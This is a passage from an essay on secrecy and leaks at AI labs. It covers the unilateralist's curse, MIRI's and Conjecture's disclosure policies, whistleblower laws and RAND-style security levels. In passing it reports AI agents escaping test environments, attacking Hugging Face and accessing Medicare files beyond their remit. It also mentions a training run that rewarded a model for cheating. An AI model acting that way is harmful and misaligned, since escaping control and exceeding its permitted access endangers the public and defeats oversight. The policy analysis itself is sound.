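If the labs share a flaw, the total risk of a disaster can't exceed 10 per cent, no matter how many labs there are. But several disasters at once become more likely, because whatever defeats the precautions at one lab may defeat them at the others.

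Labs also respond to one another, so a frightening incident at one lab could lower the risk at the others, while pressure from more competitors could raise it.

### When one optimist is enough

A harmful leak also becomes more likely as more people are able to reveal the secret. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each judges separately whether it would do good. The action happens if even one of them thinks it would, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic judgement. The larger the group, the more likely it is that its most optimistic member is badly mistaken.

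For example, suppose that several well-meaning people of ordinary judgment know an insight, and that releasing it would do one unit of harm. Each person independently estimates the effect of release, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is also one unit. Each person then has a 16 per cent chance of mistaking the release for a good idea. If any one of five people can release the insight, the chance that somebody does is 58 per cent, and with ten people it is 82 per cent.

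Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position defer to the group to some extent. The next table shows the results five people would get under different rules, both when the release would do one unit of harm and when it would do one unit of good.

| Rule | Chance of a harmful release | Chance of a useful release |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person can release it | 58% | Over 99% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
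| Everyone must agree | Under 1% | 42% |

A majority vote does well in both cases, but only because the errors are independent. Colleagues at a lab read the same documents and hear the same arguments, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. If all five made exactly the same error, the chance of a harmful release would be 16 per cent under every rule. A vote would also be a poor safeguard if the whole group had an interest in hiding something.

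The curse affects labs as well as individuals. If several labs could run a system that might be dangerous, the lab that thought the danger was smallest would probably run it first.

*Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models*, a forum post for alignment researchers, argues that because researchers disagree about how AI could become dangerous, almost any idea looks harmless to somebody. If they all repeat whatever seems harmless to them, the ideas that really are dangerous will get out. If they instead confide only in people who agree with them, each group will be stuck in an echo chamber. The post proposes that people who hear an idea from someone who considers it dangerous should keep it to themselves, unless they already knew it or later discover it independently. This leaves the decision to the person who had the idea, so it doesn't help if that person wrongly thinks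 the idea is harmless.

### MIRI stops publishing by default

MIRI worried that its safety research might help incautious developers. In November 2018, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes this as a policy for its research overall.

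Soares had other reasons besides the danger of helping others build more capable systems. He thought that outsiders would gain little from half-formed ideas, and that explaining them took time away from research. His most unusual reason was that some researchers at MIRI had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside the group.

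He expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to recruit, raise money and get outside criticism, and he expected other researchers to learn less from its work. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, who thought the step was useful if only because others could learn from its consequences.

There has been little to learn from MIRI's private research. In December 2020 the organisation reported limited progress on the directions it had been pursuing. Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, quotes a later MIRI update as saying that its main research initiative had "largely failed". In 2023 MIRI turned towards policy and public communication. About a year after Bourgon's update, a staff member replied to a forum post by Roko that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

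MIRI doesn't seem to have announced an end to the policy, but it now has much less research to keep secret. Secrecy may have contributed to the failure by cutting researchers off from criticism, or the problem may have been too hard. It is also hard to credit the policy with preventing an accident, because ideas that didn't work would probably have been of little use to a careless lab.

### Conjecture's three levels

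Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) contains more detailed rules. Conjecture is a company in London that works on alignment, and it expected its staff to come across ways of making AI more capable in the course of that work. Its stated concern was information that speeds up progress towards AGI, including the capabilities of "companies, teams, or people without restraint". It gave every project one of three levels:

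| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make the project more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named people on a written list | Agreement of every project member and the company's infohazard coordinator |
| Private | Particular groups, such as the company or another organisation | Agreement of every project member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and there is no reliable way back |

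At Conjecture, any new technical project that might conceivably make AI more capable was to start as secret. Staff were to share secrets only with people who needed them, by word of mouth where possible. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator and had access to everything. Conjecture said that it would dismiss anyone who leaked on purpose, including its leaders. Employees were not to reveal even that the company was using a published technique to train models faster, since that could draw attention to the technique.

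Conjecture justified the small groups with a calculation. If each of 30 people has a 95 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 do so is 21 per cent (0.95^30). With five people, it is 77 per cent. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reached a similar conclusion four years later. The central principle of their security levels is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people know all of it.

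The rules are a strong defence against the unilateralist's curse because no single optimist can release a secret, but they may be too strict. In the example with five people, requiring everyone to agree blocks a useful release more often than not, and every extra person who learns the secret makes agreement harder. Conjecture intended the policy to prevent accidental leaks and left protection against spies to separate security rules. A coordinator who knew every secret would have been an especially attractive target for a spy.

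Conjecture is apparently still in business. A March 2026 copy of its home page, kept by Longterm Wiki, includes an invitation for customers to request a demonstration but no mention of the policy. The company planned to review the policy every three months, but there seems to be no public account of how the policy worked or whether anything leaked.

### No known accident from a leak

No publicly known accident at an AI lab has resulted from leaked information, so the case for this route relies on reasoning rather than past cases. OpenAI's agents went out of control at the lab that had built them, and no known accident followed the leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the danger is small. AI systems have only recently become capable enough to cause an accident like the one in July, and a lab that had used stolen secrets would have reason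 to hide both the accident and its use of the secrets.

The Soviet nuclear programme, which used stolen American information and had a terrible safety record, is a partial precedent. In September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, where the Soviet Union made plutonium for its bombs, after the tank's cooling system failed. The authorities eventually evacuated more than 10,000 people. But the explosion came eight years after the first Soviet nuclear test and resulted from how the site stored its waste. Spying probably saved the programme no more than a year or two, and the Soviet Union might have stored the waste just as badly without spying.

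## When leaks prevent harm, and what secrecy costs

The Soviet government kept the 1957 Mayak explosion secret and confirmed it only in 1989. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, described it in *New Scientist* in 1976, but the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed his account as rubbish. Before the confirmation, people who ran waste stores elsewhere had little chance to learn from what had gone wrong. An insider who revealed the explosion when it happened would have leaked a state secret, and would probably have done some good.

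A leak from an AI lab can also prevent harm, through much the same steps by which other leaks cause it. The information has to reach someone who can act on it and would not soon have learned it anyway, and that person has to do something that makes harm less likely.

### What gets out and who hears it

Whether a leak is likely to help depends mostly on what it contains and who receives it. Confidential information may be evidence of danger or wrongdoing, such as a test result that managers ignored, or technical know-how, such as a training method. A regulator may be able to order a company to stop doing something dangerous, and a newspaper may embarrass it into stopping. A rival company can't do either, but it can use the know-how.

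| Who receives it | Evidence of danger or wrongdoing | Technical know-how |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Most likely to help, if the regulator has the power and skill to act | Little direct danger, but spies have one more place to look |
| Press | Can force a company to act, but may also alert attackers | Reaches everybody, including careless developers |
| Rival lab | Can warn the rival about a flaw in its own systems, or make it hurry | Shortens the lead |

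Labs face similar choices when they decide what to publish. In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out that a lab can share a finding with the public, screened applicants, safety researchers or a few named people. They also note that a lab can publish later if it waits, but can't take back what it has published. This is a good reason to hesitate before revealing a training method, but a weaker reason to hold back evidence of danger, because harm that can't be undone may happen during the wait.

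### Safety reports that reveal a capability

Suppose an engineer learns that an unreleased model broke out of its test environment and that managers plan to release it anyway. A report about this would be evidence of danger, but it would also reveal that the lab has a model capable of breaking out, which could encourage rivals to hurry.

The engineer can often leave out most of what a rival would want. A regulator needs to know what the model did, who knew about it and what they decided, but probably not how the lab trained the model. The published accounts of the attack on Hugging Face suggest this is practical, since readers learned how OpenAI's agents got out but not how to build agents that could do the same.

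Warning others safely about a danger is harder when the method itself is the problem. If a training run rewards a model for cheating, as one at OpenAI did, an engineer can't explain the danger without partly describing the run, so the choice of audience matters more. The engineer could give the details to a regulator that can keep them confidential, and tell the public only that the problem exists, if they tell the public at all.

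Reporting a lab's poor security is risky because evidence that its weights are easy to steal would also help a thief. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about security at OpenAI avoided this problem because it went to the company's board. The Financial Times' December 2026 report on the labs' security ratings was public, but it did not describe how to break into any particular system. Foreign intelligence services had presumably found out for themselves that the labs were vulnerable, so they probably learned less from the article than legislators and customers did.

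If several labs use a method with a hidden flaw, the first to discover the flaw could prevent accidents at rival labs by telling them about it. An employee who does this without permission has to guess whether a rival will fix its own systems or just conclude that a competitor is in trouble and speed up its own work.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Sam Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it. A few days later Vox described leaked company documents,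 some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity. OpenAI then told former employees it would not take their equity and released most of them from the promise.

This is one of the clearest cases of a useful leak. The documents dealt with contracts and contained no research, so they did not help anyone build a better model. Going to the press was sensible because it was unclear which regulator, if any, would have acted. OpenAI changed its policy within days. The leak helped safety indirectly, by making former employees freer to warn people about the company's systems, but nobody can point to an accident that this prevented.

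### What Google and OpenAI disclosed late

In September 2026, after a report in the Wall Street Journal, Google confirmed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a test in May. By the time the public heard about it, roughly four months after the test, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. If Google knew in May what had happened and had warned other labs, OpenAI might have checked its own test environments before the attack in July. But OpenAI had also failed to act on warnings from its own staff and monitoring tools, so a warning from a competitor might not have changed much.

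OpenAI learned in August 2026 that one of its agents had opened files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and almost six weeks later. A company may need some of that time to work out what an agent did. But until the government was told, it couldn't check its own systems or decide whether to warn anyone. An employee who told Australian officials in August might have breached a confidentiality agreement, but would probably have helped, without needing to reveal how OpenAI trained the agent.

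### Warnings about dangers that are still legal

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but a lab can do dangerous things with a new technology before any law forbids them. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, complained about this gap in a June 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

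The letter's signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to tolerate open criticism, as long as employees protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against people who publicly revealed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. They accepted that employees should first use a good internal process if one existed, but thought employees should otherwise be free to go to the public. The letter has no legal force, and its signatories didn't say what to do when a warning can't be separated from a trade secret. They asked only that employees avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily.

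California has gone further with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company who can investigate. The danger must come from a "catastrophic" risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may also report breaches of SB 53, and the largest developers must offer them an anonymous internal channel.

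These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. They also don't cover anyone who goes to the press. They probably wouldn't have covered an employee who told Australia about the Medicare files, since a foreign government isn't on the list of recipients and the damage was probably far below the threshold. If the access was illegal, California's general whistleblower law might have protected a report to American authorities.

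The EU AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, opened an online tool in November 2025 for people who work with AI developers to report breaches of the Act. They can send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously, but the tool can't protect them from dismissal. That protection comes from a separate EU directive, which applies to reports about the AI Act from August 2026. The directive also protects some people who go public, for example if the authorities didn't act in time or the danger is imminent.

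The EU tool is only for reporting breaches of the Act. However, the Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may well be a breach. Geography is a bigger limitation, because an engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels but probably can't rely on a European directive to protect their job.

### The American bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect more people than SB 53, and for less extreme warnings. It covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger was neither illegal nor catastrophic. They could also report any security lapse that might let somebody steal a state-of-the-art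 AI system, so the act would protect an engineer who warned a regulator that model weights were badly guarded.

An employer that retaliated would have to give the employee their job back and pay them compensation plus double their lost wages. The employee would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could usually go to court if the department hadn't decided within 180 days. Employees could not sign these rights away in a contract, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's could not have stopped Kokotajlo from using them.

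Retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe how OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objections to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination, an accusation she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The bill would make such disputes somewhat easier for employees by adopting the rules of an aviation whistleblower law. An employee would have to show only that their report contributed to the dismissal, and the employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

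The bill protects reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and people in the company who can deal with the problem. It does not protect reports to the press, the public or independent safety researchers. It also does not specify whether a foreign agency counts as a regulator, which would have mattered in the Medicare case. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that the bill offers no financial reward, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays people who report securities fraud.

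The bill may leave another gap when a warning contains a trade secret, because it protects only "lawful" acts of reporting. Since 2016, federal law has allowed people to reveal a trade secret to a government official in confidence, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who describes a secret training run to warn that it is dangerous, though legal, might therefore keep their job but still be sued for revealing the secret. A court might read the bill more generously, but insiders would especially want a clear answer for this kind of report.

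Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026, eighteen months after it was introduced. In late September its main sponsor, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. He and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that lawmakers hoped to pass the defence bill by the end of the year. If neither measure passes before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce their proposals.

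Their prospects wouldn't be hopeless. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the bill's six original sponsors are Democrats and that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November.

Congress could also weaken existing protection. As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most capable models, would have moved frontier safety law from the states to the federal government (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). That might have displaced parts of SB 53. Kasanmascheff reports that a revised outline from November would generally let states keep laws at least as protective.

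### Arguments for openness

Insiders who leak a training method can sometimes appeal to the principle of openness, which has served science well. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom examined whether openness would serve AI equally well. He considered openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals separately, because each may have different effects.

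He thought more openness would mostly be good in the short term, since more people could use what already exists. He also thought openness about safety techniques and goals would probably be good in the long term. Others can use a safety method once it is published, and they have less reason to fear a developer that publishes its goals.

Bostrom was more worried about openness on code and science. If everybody has the same methods, the leading developer may have no time for precautions that slow it down. But openness also makes it harder for one small group to take all the benefits of AI for itself, and it lets outsiders work on controlling advanced systems. He thought the balance might depend partly on whose welfare counts most. Faster progress could save people alive now who would otherwise die of diseases that AI might help cure. Someone who cares mainly about the many people who might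 live in the future has more reason to accept delay in return for safety.

Bostrom's analysis supports treating evidence of wrongdoing differently from know-how, but it is harder to apply to evidence about capabilities. He thought openness about capabilities might also make the AI race tighter, and evidence that a model is dangerous is often evidence of what it can do.

Shevlane and Dafoe considered how published research can help defenders as well as attackers. In computer security, disclosure often helps defenders more. A researcher reports a flaw, the manufacturer fixes it, and the fix can reach millions of computers within days. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that AI research would usually work this way, because many harmful uses of AI exploit people or institutions rather than software, and no software update can stop people from believing a convincing fake. They therefore warned AI researchers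 against simply adopting the disclosure habits of computer security.

Whether a leak helps defenders now seems to depend on the capability it reveals. Frontier models have become good at finding flaws in software, which defenders can fix. A leak revealing that an unreleased model can break into a widely used program could give the program's maker a head start on fixing it, especially if the maker heard first. A leak about a model's ability to help with biological weapons would help defenders less, since a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update. Neither case is a reason to leak the model's weights or training method, because defenders can respond to a warning without them.

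Secrecy can also prevent outside researchers from finding faults. Wasil and colleagues accept this drawback, but argue that sharing results with everybody favours the least cautious developers. They propose, among other measures, storing findings in private repositories with a date stamp. Presumably researchers could then prove later that they had made a discovery first without publishing it at the time. They also acknowledge that their case relies on the leading labs being fairly responsible. If those labs aren't, keeping knowledge in a few companies may be worse than spreading it. An employee who has watched managers ignore warnings may understandably reach that conclusion, but leaking a method gives it to other developers without making any of them more responsible.

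### Whether better security encourages racing

*Hot Take*, a forum post, argues that securing AI labs could make things worse. It starts with two extreme cases. If anyone could steal any trained model, nobody would gain much profit or military advantage from training one, so few would invest in it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate all the others, so everyone would have a huge incentive to build it first. Each improvement in security moves the world a little from the first case towards the second.

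The post then raises a problem with this argument. Investors had just put $40 billion into OpenAI, even though several governments could probably steal a model from any leading lab. If theft destroyed the reward for building AGI, those investors should not have invested.

A likely explanation is that theft reduces the commercial reward much less than the argument assumes. A lab earns money by selling a reliable service to customers. A government that stole its model would probably use it for spying, and a company that openly sold a stolen model would risk being sued. Investors can therefore expect to profit despite poor security, so better security probably wouldn't make them much more willing to invest.

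The argument works better for governments that want a military advantage, because a stolen copy could cancel that advantage. But poor security also gives a government a reason to hurry if it thinks a rival will soon steal its best system and wants to use the system first. Better security also protects the leader's lead, which gives it more time for precautions. Armstrong and colleagues model safety as lead divided by enmity, so if security doubled the lead and made defeat 50% worse, the leader would still be a third safer. If security made defeat worse by a larger factor than it increased the lead, the leader would be less safe, as *Hot Take* predicts.

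There seems to be no direct evidence about which effect is larger. The post presents the idea tentatively and notes that it leaves out misuse, which makes the case for security much stronger.

### Work at SL4 and SL5

Security has more immediate costs for the people who work under it. The first two of RAND's five security levels consist mostly of ordinary good practice. At SL3 employees begin to notice the restrictions, and at the two highest levels, which are meant to keep out states, security changes how they work and to some extent how they live. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list these measures, among others, for protecting algorithmic insights:

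| | SL4 | SL5, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Compartments | Encryption separates projects, and the most sensitive insights need two people for access | Nobody works in more than one of the top compartments |
| Vetting | Monitoring for signs of insider risk, and a duty to report relationships | Government clearance or an equivalent check |
| Place of work | Remote work only from approved fixed locations, and strict rules on foreign travel | No remote work on insights, further travel limits, and living quarters on site |
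| Communication | Review of publications and social media posts, and no outside devices in secure areas | No sharing of insights outside approved rooms and systems |

Some of the measures would seem strange to an engineer from an ordinary technology company. At SL4, staff must take holidays and rotate between duties, so that others can notice irregularities while the usual person is away. Guards or machines check people as they leave secure areas, and the lab bans AI coding assistants that run on outside computers. At SL5, the networks holding the most protected insights have no connection to the outside world, and the rules stay in force even if important systems break down.

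Compartments are especially harmful to AI research because good ideas often combine knowledge from several areas. A researcher who studies training data may need to know how another team changed the model, but at SL5 nobody in a top compartment could work on both the data and the model. Special buildings and clearances can take years to arrange, so a lab that waits until it needs them will get them too late.

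The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed strongly about the measures that would slow work down most. They mostly agreed that the threat was real and that more security would be burdensome, but differed on whether the protection justified the burden at a particular company.

A lab might hesitate to adopt SL4 because the measures could slow its own research more than they slow its rivals'. As a rough calculation, suppose they slow the lab's research by 20 per cent, an invented figure. After a year the lab is 2.4 months behind where it would have been. If a leaked method would save a rival five months, the measures protect the lab's lead only if they prevent at least one such leak about every two years. If a typical leak saves a rival only one month, they have to prevent more than two leaks a year.

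This calculation covers only the lead over competitors. A lab might still want SL4 to keep a state from stealing a system that could help with biological weapons, even if the measures made the lab lose ground commercially. Slower progress may also benefit society, provided that less careful labs don't use the time to pull ahead.

### Safety research and reporting in a closed lab

Strict security could slow safety research more than other research. Safety researchers learn a lot by experimenting on the most capable model available. They train it in different ways, look for situations in which it misbehaves, and examine its internal workings. The more people a lab allows to do this, the more chances a spy has to get in. If every experiment needs approval, researchers will try fewer. Some researchers may be unable to take their results out of the secure area, because detailed data about a model's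 internal workings could reveal something about its weights.

Secrecy would also hinder outside scrutiny. At a lab that had reached SL5, outsiders like those who investigated the attack on Hugging Face might wait months for clearance to see the most protected material. A lab could shorten the wait by clearing several evaluators in advance, which would fit Dario Amodei's proposal on outside evaluators. It could also apply the strictest rules only to its weights and a few important methods, and keep test results and incident reports open to more of its staff.

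Limiting what each team knows also makes it harder for employees to notice danger. One team may know that a model cheats during training, while another knows that the model's test environment has a weak point. Someone who knew both facts might stop the test, but rules meant to keep spies from combining such information also keep honest colleagues from doing so.

Secrecy may also make it harder for people who notice a danger to report it. RAND's SL2 includes whistleblower protection, which should remain in place at higher levels, but several SL4 measures could expose a whistleblower. One is the "canary trap", in which a lab gives people slightly different false details to tell who passed them on. A trap set for spies would also identify an employee who sent a document to a regulator. Monitoring of staff could reveal that someone has contacted a journalist. Restricting information can also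 expose people, because if only five of them know about a dangerous test, a manager who hears of an anonymous complaint about it has only those five to suspect.

Conjecture used a calculation about leaks to justify small groups, and the same calculation applies to warnings. If each person who knows about a danger has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of them does is 79 per cent in a group of thirty and 23 per cent in a group of five. At that rate, the smaller group would usually fail to report a danger that people outside the lab need to know about, though stronger legal protection could make each person more likely to report it.

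Governments have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI labs have. American intelligence agencies have inspectors general, who can investigate inside an agency and receive complaints containing classified information, so employees can report to them without making secrets public. A highly secure AI lab could have a similar office, staffed by people with access to every compartment. The office would need to be independent of the lab's managers and able to contact the authorities without the managers' permission. In 2019 the inspector general for the US intelligence agencies judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be urgent and credible, but the acting director of national intelligence at first withheld it from Congress. Lawmakers received it only after the dispute became public.
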